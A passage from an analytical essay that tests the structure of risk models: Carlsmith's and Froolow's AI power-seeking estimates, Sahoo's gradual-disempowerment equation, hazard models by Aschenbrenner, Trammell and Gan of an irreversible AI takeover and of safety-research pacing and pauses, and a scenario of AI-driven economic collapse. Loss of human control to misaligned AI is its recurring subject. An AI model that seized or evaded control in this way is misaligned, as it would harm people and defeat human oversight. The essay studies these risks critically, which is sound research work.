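| Growth ends in collapse before 2100 | Depends on technology improving in single steps, too slowly or at high cost |
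| Technology prevents collapse | Depends on progress continuing fast enough and cheaply enough |
| Collapse begins by a particular date | Changes with the estimate of resources |

The MIT team's most careful statement was that growth would reach its limits within a century if present trends continued unchanged. William Page, one of the Sussex researchers, recognised that the team was trying to show what could happen without action. None of the tests refutes the conditional statement, but they count against the team's further claim that revisions to the model were unlikely to change its broad conclusions, because one structural change changed them.

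Structural tests can also give a modeller only limited confidence. World3 has about 150 equations, far too many for critics to try every combination of alternatives. *Computation and the Human Predicament*, published in American Scientist, describes a detailed study of the equations that did not increase confidence in the model's predictions. Nordhaus's small model leaves out most of the world, but a reader can see exactly which assumption changes its result.

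### A structural test on an AI risk model

Structural tests are also useful for models that produce a probability. In 2021 Joseph Carlsmith estimated the risk from power-seeking AI by multiplying the probabilities of six steps that would all have to occur for a catastrophe. Froolow, a modeller with a background in health economics, noticed that this structure does not represent time, so it does not give the chance that AI development reaches catastrophe before something else prevents it.

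Solving alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend, could prevent an AI catastrophe. In Froolow's 2022 survey, the median date for a catastrophe was between 2054 and 2057, and the median date for solving alignment was 2060. Anyone who used only the medians would conclude that the solution would come just too late.

This conclusion overlooks the spread of the forecasts. Suppose three people expect a catastrophe in 2040, 2055 and 2070 respectively, and alignment in 2050, 2060 and 2080. The median date for catastrophe is five years before the median date for alignment, but alignment comes first in three of the nine possible pairings of a catastrophe date with an alignment date.

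Froolow built a model with three possible outcomes: an out-of-control AI catastrophe, an unrelated catastrophe, and a solution to alignment. The simulation drew dates from the survey answers thousands of times and recorded which outcome came first. Froolow kept the probability of each step fixed at its survey average, so that only the model's structure would affect the result. The estimated risk of an out-of-control AI catastrophe fell by about a third, from 9.8 percent to 6.7 percent.

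The total risk to humanity fell by less, because in some runs another disaster, such as a pandemic or a lasting dictatorship, happened first. Delaying the invention of AI from 2024 to 2070 roughly halved the risk of an out-of-control catastrophe, because it left more time to solve alignment.

The new structure treats alignment as a single discovery that removes the risk completely, although progress could come in stages or fail to spread to every developer. Some of the survey questions were also ambiguous. Because of these weaknesses, Froolow does not claim that 6.7 percent is the right answer, or that the new model is better than Carlsmith's for every purpose. The test shows that a reasonable change in structure can move the estimate as much as a substantial disagreement about the probabilities would.

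A different change to the model's structure could increase the estimate. Nate Soares has argued that catastrophe may be the default, so that several things have to go right to prevent it. If six things must all go wrong for a catastrophe, and each has an 80 percent chance of going wrong, the risk is 26 percent. If six things must all go right to avoid one, and each has an 80 percent chance of going right, the risk is 74 percent. A modeller who only refined the six probabilities would miss this difference, which comes from whether the model lists the conditions for catastrophe or the conditions for avoiding it.

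## Applying the tests to a model of institutional decay

In March 2026, Subramanyam Sahoo published a model in which institutions that delegate decisions to AI gradually lose the ability to take those decisions back. It builds on Kulveit and colleagues' idea of gradual disempowerment. In Sahoo's account, AI systems that rank information by engagement keep officials busy with visible crises. People who work to prevent slower dangers lose funding and practice, and institutions with fewer capable people hand more decisions to AI.

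### The equation and its results

The model's central quantity is capacity, the ability of human institutions to contest and change what AI systems recommend. It changes once a year:

next year's capacity = this year's capacity × (1 − 0.08 × delegation − 0.09 if unused)

Delegation is the share, from 0 to 1, of decisions about resources that institutions make without human deliberation. An institution with 100 units of capacity that delegates half of its decisions and keeps its capacity in use has 96 units a year later. If it instead delegates all of its decisions and leaves its capacity unused, it has 83. In a further equation, delegation rises as capacity falls, but Sahoo does not specify the equation's form.

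With these numbers, Sahoo reports a point of no return after 15 to 20 years, or after 8 to 50 years across all the parameters tested. Ordinary safeguards, such as registers in which people can object to AI decisions, move the central estimate from 18 years to 25. Reserving separate staff and money for long-term work moves it to 38. Sahoo concludes that only a thorough redesign of institutions would preserve human control, and considers this robust because the point of no return appears under every set of parameters.

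### Capacity can only fall

Both terms in the equation subtract, so capacity never rises. Replacing 0.08 and 0.09 with other positive numbers changes how fast capacity falls but cannot show whether institutions might recover. The agreement between Sahoo's runs is therefore not evidence that recovery is impossible.

The result about safeguards arises for the same reason. In this equation, a safeguard can only reduce the yearly loss. If institutions delegate everything and never use their capacity, cutting the loss from 17 percent a year to about 12.5 percent moves the point of no return from 18 years to 25, and cutting it to about 8.5 percent moves it to 38. Capacity still shrinks towards zero in both cases, as it would with any safeguard that left some yearly loss.

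Sahoo also reports that capacity recovers under the full redesign. The published equation cannot produce a recovery, so this result must depend on something not in the equation.

### Whether two stable outcomes can follow

Sahoo states that the system has two stable outcomes: institutions that start with high capacity can limit delegation, while those that start with low capacity end up delegating everything. The high-capacity outcome is stable only if capacity recovers after a small loss, but nothing in the equation makes it recover. With any lasting delegation, capacity shrinks towards zero from every starting level. If there is no delegation and people use their capacity, it stays at its current level, whether that is 90 percent or 10 percent.

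The claim could still partly hold if delegation stopped completely whenever capacity was above a certain level. Institutions above that level would keep their capacity and the others would lose it. But any capacity lost to a shock would never return, so enough small shocks would push any institution below the level.

Models that let people regain skills can produce two stable long-run outcomes. In *The Geometry of Learning Under AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026), skill improves with use and decays without it, and a person's starting point determines which outcome follows. Huang and Vishnoi note that decay alone does not make the loss irreversible. *The enrichment paradox* also includes a relearning term, which depends on how much capability people still have and how many tasks they still do themselves. In its simulations, requiring people to do 20 percent of tasks without AI preserved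 92 percent more capability than the baseline.

The difference affects how much an institution's starting condition matters. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, accepts Sahoo's chain of causes but doubts that institutions are healthy to begin with. Among other evidence, it cites a rise in the share of American adults at the lowest levels of literacy, from 19 percent in 2017 to 28 percent in 2023. If capacity falls by 17 percent a year in Sahoo's equation, starting with half as much brings the point of no return less than four years closer, but in a model with two stable outcomes, the same change could cause the collapse of an institution that would otherwise have survived.

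### The break-even rate and the missing threshold

Sahoo defines the point of no return as the moment when capacity falls below a threshold, but doesn't give the threshold's value. One way to infer it is to assume full delegation and constant disuse. Capacity then falls by 17 percent a year, and about 3.5 percent (0.83^18) is left after 18 years.

Suppose that 3.5 percent is the threshold, and that institutions also rebuild a fraction r of their missing capacity each year by hiring and training people. If C is capacity as a fraction of its original level, then

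next year's C = 0.83C + r(1 − C)

If society rebuilds a fraction r of its missing capacity each year, capacity settles at r/(0.17 + r). This equals the 3.5 percent threshold when r is about 0.006, so rebuilding slightly more than 0.6 percent of the missing capacity each year would keep society above the threshold forever. That break-even rate is very low, although a society with 4 percent of its original capacity would hardly be safe.

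The low rate also depends on the form of the rebuilding term, which is largest when almost no capacity is left. That form would suit an institution that can hire experts from elsewhere. If an institution needs its own experts to train new ones, r × C × (1 − C) is a better term, and the break-even rate rises to about 17.6 percent, nearly thirty times as high. If people can relearn only by doing tasks themselves, as in *The enrichment paradox*, full delegation stops the rebuilding and no rate is high enough. The outcome therefore depends on how institutions relearn, which Sahoo's equation does not represent.

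Another way to look for the threshold is to use the three time ranges that Sahoo reports. The table shows how much capacity would remain at each reported point of no return, under two assumptions about how institutions behave.

| Yearly loss from delegation and from disuse | Reported point of no return | Capacity left if institutions delegate everything and use no capacity | Capacity left if they delegate half and keep capacity in use |
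|---|---|---|---|
| 3% and 2% | 40–50 years | 8–13% | 47–55% |
| 8% and 9% | 15–20 years | 2–6% | 44–54% |
| 15% and 15% | 8–12 years | 1–6% | 39–54% |

Under full delegation and constant disuse, no single threshold fits all three ranges. A threshold of 3.5 percent fits the last two, but the slowest decline would take 65 years to reach it instead of 40 to 50 years. If institutions delegate half of their decisions and keep their capacity in use, any threshold from 47 to 54 percent fits all three ranges. With a threshold of 50 percent, the break-even rate for the simple rebuilding term would be 4 percent a year instead of 0.6 percent.

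Readers therefore cannot tell from the reported dates whether the point of no return comes when institutions have lost half of their capacity or nearly all of it. They cannot work it out from the equation either, because it works the same way above and below any threshold. A quantity that shrinks by a fixed percentage every year will eventually fall below any threshold a modeller chooses, so it is not surprising that Sahoo found a crossing in every scenario.

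### Where the 8 and 9 percent come from

Sahoo bases the two loss rates on a dozen studies of people and organisations. Some of the figures Sahoo attributes to these studies are monthly losses of individual skill, but Sahoo uses them to support much smaller yearly losses in institutions. For example, Sahoo writes that people who rely on AI lose 10 to 15 percent of their ability to correct it each month, then suggests a yearly rate of 10 to 15 percent for institutions. A loss of 10 percent a month compounds to 72 percent after a year, and would reduce capacity to 3.5 percent in less than three years.

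Institutions may well forget more slowly than individuals, because they keep records and train replacements. Sahoo calls the 9 percent figure conservative compared with individual skill loss. But if institutions and individuals differ this much, a modeller needs measurements of institutions.

Sahoo attributes the monthly figure to 2021 work by Bansal and others. An earlier experiment on how well people correct an AI, reported in *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019), does not show such a decline. Workers played an online game in which an AI named Marvin advised them on whether objects were defective. They gained 4 cents for accepting correct advice and lost 16 cents for accepting wrong advice. Over repeated rounds they mostly became better at knowing when to override Marvin, although they improved little when its mistakes followed no clear pattern. The experiment did not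 track workers over months. Workers also could not learn the inspection task itself during the game, so the experiment could not have shown them losing that skill.

Several of Sahoo's other citations do not seem to match their sources. For the finding that complex cognitive skills decline by 10 to 20 percent a month without practice, Sahoo cites Lewandowsky, Oberauer and Brown's *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory* (2009), which argues against the idea that short-term memories fade simply because time passes. For losses of 10 to 15 percent when important roles change hands, Sahoo cites Leggett's *Feeding the Beast*, which argues that corporate capitalism may already be a dangerous superintelligence. Sahoo also cites Argote and Miron-Spektor's *Organizational Learning* (2011) for the knowledge that manufacturers lose through outsourcing. That paper offers a theoretical framework,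 so any figures in it for those losses would have to come from other research.

Sahoo states the 8 percent rate most directly when describing a 1989 book by John Donahue, which supposedly tracked the loss of capability as Britain privatised prisons. The book could not have done this, because the first privately managed prison in modern Britain, Wolds, received its first prisoners on 6 April 1992, according to Bottomley and James's *From experiment to expansion*. HM Inspectorate of Prisons (2007) also dates the opening to April 1992 and calls Wolds the first private prison in Europe.

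There is better evidence on individuals, but it does not give a single rate of decay. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) combined 457 reports on skills that involve movement. People who stopped practising lost half their gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months and half their gains in speed after about 13 months. If the rate of loss is constant, these figures imply yearly losses of 72 percent for accuracy and 47 percent for speed. In *Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training*, trainees kept between 60 and 76 percent of their gains after a year, depending on the measure.

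*The enrichment paradox* estimates forgetting rates for people who rely on automation. At these rates, a year of full delegation would lead airline pilots to lose about 2 percent of their skill and doctors who perform colonoscopies to lose about 65 percent. The paper fits each rate to a single observed decline, so neither is precise. Sahoo's 8 percent falls within this range, but the range is so wide that almost any other plausible number would too.

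### The federal budget case

Sahoo tests the model against US federal spending. Adjusted for inflation, spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, a drop of 39 percent. Sahoo counts infrastructure research, preparedness and long-term planning as prevention. The money did not return after the economy recovered from the 2008 financial crisis, which Sahoo interprets as a sign that institutions had lost the capacity to rebuild.

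Sahoo reports that prevention fell from 86 to 52 percent of total federal spending, but these percentages seem to be shares of prevention and crisis spending combined. They cannot be shares of all federal spending, because the government spent about $2.7 trillion in 2007, and the $150 billion for prevention is only around 5 percent of that. If $150 billion is 86 percent of a total, the total is about $174 billion. If the later figure of $92 billion is 52 percent, the total is about $177 billion. Crisis spending would then have risen from about $24 billion to $85 billion, which would support Sahoo's claim that crises crowd out prevention, provided that the categories are sound.

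The budget figures fit the model's speed less well. The budget fell from $150 billion to $92 billion over 17 years, a loss of 2.8 percent a year. At the model's rate of 17 percent a year, only about $6 billion would have been left in 2024. If capacity fell at the same rate as the budget, it would take about 117 years to reach 3.5 percent of its starting level.

Spending is also an uncertain measure of capacity. An agency can keep its experts while it buys less equipment, or lose them while its budget grows. Congress may have cut prevention because its priorities changed, while remaining just as able to restore it. Since advanced AI was not making federal decisions for most of these years, the case cannot provide a loss rate for delegation to AI. Sahoo acknowledges that one country's budget is not enough, and proposes a test with at least 30 years of data from ten or more organisations.

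### The argument that rebuilding cannot compete

Sahoo does give a reason for expecting no recovery. Once institutions have lost enough capacity, rebuilding it would mean paying for years of training while AI systems already do the same work better and more cheaply. An institution seeking the best return on its budget would keep using the AI, even if politicians wanted to restore human control. This argument is reasonable and would explain why an institution that could recover in principle might never try.

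The equation leaves out rebuilding from the start, although the argument implies only that it stops at some point. A modeller could instead assume that institutions rebuild 10 percent of their missing capacity each year while they have at least 30 percent of their original capacity, and give up below that because the AI is so much cheaper. Even with full delegation and constant disuse, institutions that start above 30 percent then settle at about 37 percent, and those that start below it decline towards zero. This version has two stable outcomes and a point of no return at 30 percent. If institutions rebuild only 5 percent a year, all of them eventually collapse. Those that start above 30 percent avoid collapse only if the rebuilding rate is above about 7.3 percent a year, so evidence about rebuilding could change the result.

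Such evidence could come from organisations that outsourced a function and later tried to take it back. Researchers would need to record how much expertise was left, what rebuilding cost, what the outside supplier charged and whether the attempt succeeded. Sahoo's argument would gain support if organisations with little remaining expertise rarely tried or usually failed, and if cheaper suppliers made them less likely to try.

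British prisons, however, are one case in which a government reversed course after relying on private contractors. LSE Blogs reports that, after nearly 25 years in which most new prisons came through private contracts, the state financed and operated a very large new one, HMP Berwyn in Wales. But the public prison service had kept using its expertise during those years, because it still ran most existing prisons. The case therefore shows that a government can reverse course while it still has substantial capacity, but it doesn't show that a government can do so after losing nearly all of it.

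A threshold in individual skill would be easier to test. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026) proposes looking for a point at which a person's unaided performance suddenly drops as delegation to AI accumulates. A steady decline would count against a threshold. A sharp drop after a period of stable skill would support Sahoo's idea of a threshold but contradict Sahoo's equation, which predicts a smooth decline because capacity loses the same percentage each year under constant conditions.

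Institutions are harder to measure. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, note that there are no widely accepted metrics for the erosion of human decision-making, and propose some based on how power shifts between coalitions. Sahoo suggests counting how often officials challenge AI recommendations. A falling count could mean officials have lost the ability to find mistakes, or that the AI makes fewer of them. Researchers could tell these explanations apart by planting known errors in the recommendations and checking each year how many the officials catch.

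## Applying the tests to models of safety research and catastrophe

In Sahoo's equation, institutional capacity can only fall. In another group of models, protection accumulates as people pay for safety or research it. Whether catastrophe follows depends on whether this protection grows fast enough to offset the danger from new technology. Economists developed such models to study how economic growth affects existential risk. In November 2026, the economist Li Gan applied the idea to the final stages of AI development.

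### Growth as a source of danger and of protection

Aschenbrenner (2019), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, divides the economy into a sector that produces consumption and a sector that produces safety, which includes everything from nuclear treaties to laboratory protection. The chance of a catastrophe depends on both:

hazard rate = constant × consumption^ε × safety^(−β)

The exponent ε measures how strongly consumption raises the hazard rate, and β measures how strongly safety lowers it. Doubling consumption doubles the hazard rate if ε is 1, and doubling safety halves it if β is 1.

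Suppose society always devotes the same shares of its workers and scientists to each sector, and both sectors grow by 3 percent a year. The hazard rate then changes by 3 × (ε − β) percent a year. If ε is 1 and β is 1.5, it falls by 1.5 percent a year. Starting from 0.1 percent a year, the cumulative hazard never exceeds 0.001/0.015, or 0.067, so the chance that a catastrophe ever happens is about 6 percent. If ε is 1.5 and β is 1, the hazard rate rises by 1.5 percent a year and a catastrophe is eventually certain. It is also eventually certain if the exponents are equal, because the hazard rate then stays constant. With fixed shares, society therefore has a chance of long-run survival if and only if β is larger than ε.

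Aschenbrenner then lets people choose the shares, which adds a balancing loop. As people get richer, they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so they move workers and scientists into safety. If ε is 1.5 and β is 1, but consumption grows by only 1 percent a year while safety grows by 3 percent, the hazard rate falls by 1.5 percent a year instead of rising. The danger can therefore increase at first and decline later. But if ε exceeds β by too much, catastrophe may still be unavoidable.

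A later model by Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, uses a similar equation:

hazard rate = constant × A^α × x^β

Here A is the level of technology, which also sets the most that society could consume. The variable x is the fraction of this maximum that society consumes after it bans some risky products and pays for safety. If society keeps its consumption constant while technology advances, the hazard rate is proportional to A^(α−β), so it falls only if β is larger than α. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that β is larger, because otherwise only giving up consumption altogether could prevent a catastrophe. This assumption lets them study the cases in which policy matters, but their results are therefore not evidence that safety measures are strong enough.

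Survival also depends on a parameter γ, which measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people consume more. If γ is above 1, doubling consumption more than halves the value of an extra dollar, and a planner who weighs consumption against risk eventually spends enough on safety to give humanity a chance of surviving indefinitely. If γ is 1 or less, that chance is zero. In an illustrative run with γ at 1.5 and a current hazard rate of 0.1 percent a year, the chance of surviving indefinitely is about 65 percent.

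This model assumes a planner, which is an optimistic assumption about how society responds. In a forum discussion of the 2019 paper *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Carl Shulman objected that fear of being conquered can lead countries to build dangerous technologies no matter how rich they are. Higher consumption would then do little to reduce the risk.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also argue that faster technological progress usually lowers the long-run risk. If the danger comes from living with a given technology, moving past it sooner reduces exposure. In the illustrative run, jumping ten years ahead raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. If the danger comes from each new invention, doubling the speed of progress doubles the hazard rate but halves the time over which it applies, so the total risk stays the same. A newer version, *Existential Risk and Growth*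 (Trammell and Aschenbrenner 2025), concludes that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically positive and may be high.

In the economist Charles Jones's 2016 model, spending on lifesaving goods reduces each person's risk of death, and consumption does not increase that risk. Aschenbrenner makes the risk depend on the total size of the economy, because the danger from a nuclear war depends on the number of weapons, not the number per person. In 2024 Jones studied how much existential risk to accept in return for growth from AI. The risk in that model comes from developing AI, so stopping development is safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that stopping is not safe if dangerous technologies already exist. Jones's *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025) is about spending on protection.

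### Two kinds of hazard in Gan's model

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a laboratory that divides its computing power among serving customers, making AI more capable and making it safer. The model starts with the first AI that fully automates software engineering and ends with one that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control over AI, with the following hazard rate:

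hazard rate = (h + k × speed) × e^(−S)

The first term, h, is the state hazard, the monthly danger of operating a model at the current capability level. The second term is the step hazard, the danger of moving to a stronger model with unknown properties. S is the laboratory's stock of safety knowledge.

Suppose a laboratory operates a model for five months at a state hazard of 0.02 a month, then takes a step that adds 0.1 to the cumulative hazard. The total is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. If it waits ten months before the same step, the total is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. Waiting therefore makes catastrophe more likely unless the extra months of safety research cut that total by more than a third.

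Safety knowledge, S, reduces both kinds of hazard by the same factor. Adding about 0.69 (ln 2) to S halves them, whatever their current level, so cutting a hazard from 2 percent to 1 percent takes no more research than cutting it from 80 percent to 40 percent.

### From a 75 percent risk to a 17-month minimum

Gan's main inputs come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), which proposes ways for the US government to slow AI development. It supposes that development at full speed would take 18 months from the first of these systems to the last, with a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover. If independent assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it, the chance would fall to about 40 percent. The AI Futures Project gives these figures "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain about them. Gan also cites lower estimates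 from a forecasting group, which put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25 percent by 2100, and from surveys of AI researchers, with medians of 5 to 10 percent.

In Gan's scenario, a regulator promises that the combined hazard from three companies will never exceed 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6 percent per company. It also promises that no stage of development will arrive more than a year late, because the AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped. With that limit on delay, development can take at most 30 months.

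Without any safety knowledge, operating the final model would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month, 57 times the ceiling. Reducing it to the ceiling takes about 5.8 halvings. At the productivity Gan assumes, a laboratory that put all its computing power into safety research would need 2.9 months for each halving, or at least 17.2 months in total.

One policy that keeps both promises begins with a year in which the laboratory does only safety research. Computing power quadruples during that year, so the laboratory can then develop AI at the original full speed with an eighth of its computing power instead of half. It puts the rest into safety research and serves no customers until month 30. The policy still keeps both promises if safety research is only 69 percent as productive as Gan assumes, though the risk of catastrophe rises from 2 percent to 8 percent. Both figures are far below the 77 percent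 that the ceiling alone would allow over 30 months, because the hazard stays well below the ceiling for most of that time.

### The assumptions behind the result

Protection can grow in this model, so the model passes the test that Sahoo's equation fails. The model also has a break-even value, because no policy can keep both promises if safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes. Gan's results do not show whether any policy can keep both if safety research is between 57 and 69 percent as productive as assumed.

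No historical range exists for these values, because nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the chance of a catastrophe. A 57-fold reduction in 30 months is a logarithmic rate of 162 percent a year, compared with 11.5 percent for the ozone treaty. The comparison is loose, but it suggests how much progress the scenario requires.

Gan derives the assumed productivity from the AI Futures Project's two example percentages and an assumption about how to connect them. Gan treats the safety regime as a one-year pause at the start and calculates how much research would have to achieve during that year to get from 75 to 40 percent. By this calculation, a month of research with 5 percent of the laboratory's computing power removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard.

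The table applies Gan's equations to several changes, one at a time. The final hazard without safety knowledge stays at 2.82 a month except in the second and third changes. Only the 17.2 months in the first row is Gan's own figure. The times are minimums that assume all computing power goes to safety research, so a result below 30 months does not guarantee that a workable policy exists.

| Assumption | Minimum months of safety research (limit: 30) |
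|---|---|
| Gan's scenario | 17.2 |
| Ceiling of exactly 1 percent a month per company | 19.3 |
| Full-speed risk of 25 percent, same ceiling | 10.5 |
| Safety regime cuts the risk to 60 percent, not 40 | 31.5 |
| Research cannot remove 1 percent of the hazard | 20.8 |
| Research cannot remove 1.5 percent of the hazard | 25.5 |
| Research cannot remove 2 percent of the hazard | Impossible |
| Knowledge loses 3 percent of its value a month | 24.2 |
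| Knowledge loses 6 percent of its value a month | Impossible |

Gan reports that lowering the full-speed risk to 25, 10 or 5 percent leaves the break-even productivity unchanged. It stays the same because Gan lowers the ceiling in proportion, so the final hazard is always 57 times the ceiling. If the regulator keeps the original ceiling and the full-speed risk is 25 percent, the hazard has to fall only 12-fold to meet it.

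The 60 percent row changes only the second example figure. If the AI Futures Project had expected its safety regime to be that much less effective, the refitted model would show that the ceiling could not be reached before the deadline. A moderate disagreement about a number that nobody has measured is therefore enough to change whether the model reaches the ceiling in time.

### Hazards that research cannot remove

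The factor e^(−S) implies that enough research can reduce the hazard to almost nothing. But research may be unable to reduce some of the hazard, for instance because thieves could run a stolen model without its safeguards. If research can't reduce 2 percent of the hazard, it can cut the total at most 50-fold, so a 57-fold cut is impossible however fast research proceeds.

Early results would hardly show whether research can remove all of the hazard or all but the last 2 percent. After three halvings of the removable part, the total hazard would have fallen 8-fold in the first case and 7-fold in the second.

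The policy would still be useful if it missed the ceiling. With all removable danger gone, the final model would have a state hazard of 0.056 a month, slightly above the ceiling. The policy that leaves an 8 percent risk in Gan's scenario would then leave about 17 percent. That is far below 75 percent, but it is about twice the published figure and results from a change to only a fiftieth of the hazard. Better security might shrink the part that research cannot remove, in which case a model should let that part change over time.

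### Knowledge that goes out of date

In Gan's main scenario, safety knowledge never loses value, so a technique developed for an early model protects every later one. Gan also tests a version in which only half of the knowledge carries over from the first model to the last. In that version, the policy of learning first fails unless safety research is at least 7 percent more productive than assumed.

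The best time for a pause can also change. If no knowledge is lost, a one-year safety pause reduces the risk of catastrophe most when it starts immediately. If half of the knowledge is lost and research productivity triples as AI improves, the best start is after about nine months. The later pause then cuts the risk to 27 percent, compared with 30 percent for an immediate one. Neither pause would keep the hazard below Gan's ceiling.

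Knowledge could also lose value because time passes, for example if attackers gradually learned to get around a safeguard. The stock of knowledge would then stop growing once losses equalled new discoveries. If knowledge lost more than about 4 percent of its value each month, the laboratory could not meet the deadline. Above about 5.8 percent, it could never reach the ceiling, because even with all its computing power in safety research it would only be replacing what it lost.

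Slowing development can raise the risk of catastrophe if safety research is weak. If safety research achieves nothing, limiting the computing power for capability research so that development takes a year longer raises the risk by 5.4 percentage points, because dangerous models operate for longer. An early pause still lowers the risk slightly, because computing power keeps growing during the pause and the laboratory then passes through the later, more dangerous stages faster. This benefit depends on Gan's assumption that step hazard is proportional to speed. If rapid progress were disproportionately dangerous, the faster progress after a pause could increase the risk.

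Nobody can run the model on a past period, because no laboratory has yet been through the stage it describes. But researchers could test one part of it by applying safety techniques developed for older AI systems to newer ones and measuring how much of the benefit remains. This would show whether early safety research is likely to keep its value, though it would not give the probability of a catastrophe.

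### When the danger ends

Gan's main scenario counts risk only until the final model arrives, on the reasoning that a highly capable AI still under control could help make its successors safe. The growth models add up the hazard over the whole future. In those models, if a constant hazard remained after the end of Gan's scenario, the laboratory would only have postponed a catastrophe.

The 8 percent policy keeps the total risk of catastrophe at 8 percent only if the danger ends when the modelled period does, at month 30. If the final AI model stays in use and remains dangerous, its state hazard at that point is 0.025 a month. If safety research then returns to its usual 5 percent of computing power, this hazard declines by about 6 percent a month, and the total risk rises to about 39 percent. The policy is still the better choice, because development at full speed would make catastrophe almost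 certain.

### What rivalry and verification add

In Gan's model, a single laboratory follows whatever rule the regulator sets. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) applies the same hazard equation to three laboratories that compete for commercial leadership. Each gains from finishing early but bears only part of the risk it creates by rushing. They finish in 18 months, with a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. A common limit on capability research, chosen in the laboratories' joint interest, would lengthen development to 69 months and cut the risk to 4.1 percent.

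This answers part of Shulman's objection to the growth models, because the participants no longer act as one planner. It also shows why safety work may not be enough. If every laboratory had to devote 25 percent of its computing power to safety but could still race, the risk would fall only to 53.6 percent. If one laboratory slowed down alone, its rivals would also slow down, but by less.

Gan chose the strength of the competition so that racing laboratories would put half of their computing power into capability research, so it is not an independent finding. Impatience and disregard for the risk to others explain less than a tenth of the pressure needed to produce that share, and Gan attributes the rest to the contest for leadership. If real laboratories hurry for another reason, such as a belief that their own AI is safer than a rival's, removing the commercial prize might slow them less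 than the model predicts.

A 69-month schedule would also take 51 months longer than racing, but the AI Futures Project estimates that the United States has room for a delay of only about a year. A slowdown this long would therefore need an agreement with China. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) examines a pause between two countries that can monitor each other. Each is tempted to advance in secret, and the agreement lasts only while the other has enough time to detect this and respond.

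The time the lagging country would need to catch up with the leader shrinks during the pause, because both countries keep adding computing power. It falls from 12 months at the start to less than six after two years. In Gan's example, cooperation is no longer worthwhile for both sides after 18.9 months, because deterring a secret advance costs more than one of them gains from the pause. If both sides also commit to verified safety research, the agreement can last 25.5 months. Without that commitment, halving the cost of monitoring extends the limit from 18.9 to 31.8 months, while doubling it prevents an agreement from the start.

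These dates depend on assumed values for what each government gains or loses, so they are no more precise than the 75 percent figure. But the agreement weakens in the same way whatever the exact month. A government could keep the same number of inspectors and still become less able to enforce a pause, because a secret programme would need less and less time to catch up.

### Laboratory research in place of social adaptation

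Safety knowledge in Gan's model differs from protective capacity because most of the research it represents changes AI systems rather than society, for example by making the systems pursue the goals their developers intended. A full model would therefore include safety knowledge in the equation for hazards. Gan's model covers whether a laboratory keeps control of its AI, but not whether courts, hospitals and governments can cope with the effects of AI that works as intended.

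It also has no response lag. A discovery lowers the hazard as soon as the laboratory makes it, which is plausible if the same laboratory can install the safeguard immediately. If other organisations have to adopt the safeguard, as hospitals do with security patches, protection arrives later. A six-month lag would leave 24 months for useful research and raise the break-even productivity from 57 to 72 percent of the assumed value. With a lag of more than about 13 months, no policy could keep both promises even at the assumed productivity.

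Gan's model also doesn't let other harms interfere with the research. If economic disruption like that in Kasirzadeh's scenario made safety research a fifth less productive each year, the break-even value would rise to 75 percent. Disruption could also weaken the regulators who enforce the ceiling, but Gan assumes that the laboratory always obeys it.

But society could also make the laboratory's task easier. The AI Futures Project expects slower development to give people more time to react and improve institutions. In Gan's main model, extra time lowers the hazard only through safety research. If better security and oversight outside the laboratory reduced the hazard by a further 2 percent a month, research would need to halve the hazard about 5.0 times over 30 months instead of 5.8, and the break-even productivity would fall from 57 to 49 percent.

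## Applying the tests to a scenario of economic collapse

Gan models a loss of control over AI, whereas *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026), by the small investment research firm Citrini Research, describes an economy that collapses even though AI works as intended. Better known as "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", it is written as a memo from June 2028, when US unemployment has reached 10.2 percent and the S&P 500 share index has fallen 38 percent from its October 2026 peak. Citrini called it "a scenario, not a prediction", but investors reacted as if it were news. Krugman, in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, thinks it may have contributed to an 800-point fall in the Dow Jones index. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggests that no self-published work of fiction had helped cause a market dip before.

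Smith (2026), in *The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story*, separates the memo's claim that AI will disrupt many white-collar jobs and service businesses from its claim that this will crash the whole economy. Smith complains that the second claim has no explicit model, so readers cannot see what it assumes. Drawing the scenario as stocks and flows reveals most of the assumptions.

### The loop and its missing brakes

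The loop begins when AI improves and companies lay off office workers. Profit margins rise, and companies spend the savings on more AI. The displaced workers spend less, so companies that sell to consumers lose revenue and protect their margins by replacing more workers with AI. Citrini Research calls this a negative feedback loop "with no natural brake", but in system dynamics a negative loop is a balancing one, and this loop is reinforcing. It is reinforcing because two of its links reverse direction: more layoffs lead to less spending, and less revenue leads to more AI.

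The main stocks are the AI systems in use, the income that displaced workers have lost, household savings and bad debt. Lost income is a better choice than the number of unemployed people. One product manager in the memo loses a $180,000 job and ends up driving for Uber for $45,000, so she no longer counts as unemployed but has lost three-quarters of her income. Savings delay the damage, because high earners keep spending normally for two or three quarters after losing their jobs. Debt adds a second reinforcing loop. Software companies default on their loans, the life insurers that funded those loans take losses, and lenders start to doubt $13 trillion of mortgages that depend on steady salaries.

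The scenario mentions at least five balancing feedbacks but weakens each one.

| Balancing feedback | What happens to it in the scenario |
|---|---|
| Falling prices | Customers save money, but nobody spends the savings elsewhere |
| New jobs | They appear, but AI makes dozens of roles obsolete for each new one |
| Monetary policy | Rate cuts help lenders but not the workers AI replaces |
| Fiscal policy | Politicians are still debating proposals in June 2028 |
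| Cost of computing | AI keeps getting cheaper, however much companies buy |

The result therefore fails the first two tests. Nothing people do to reduce the danger has a noticeable effect, and protective capacity does not grow during the two years described.

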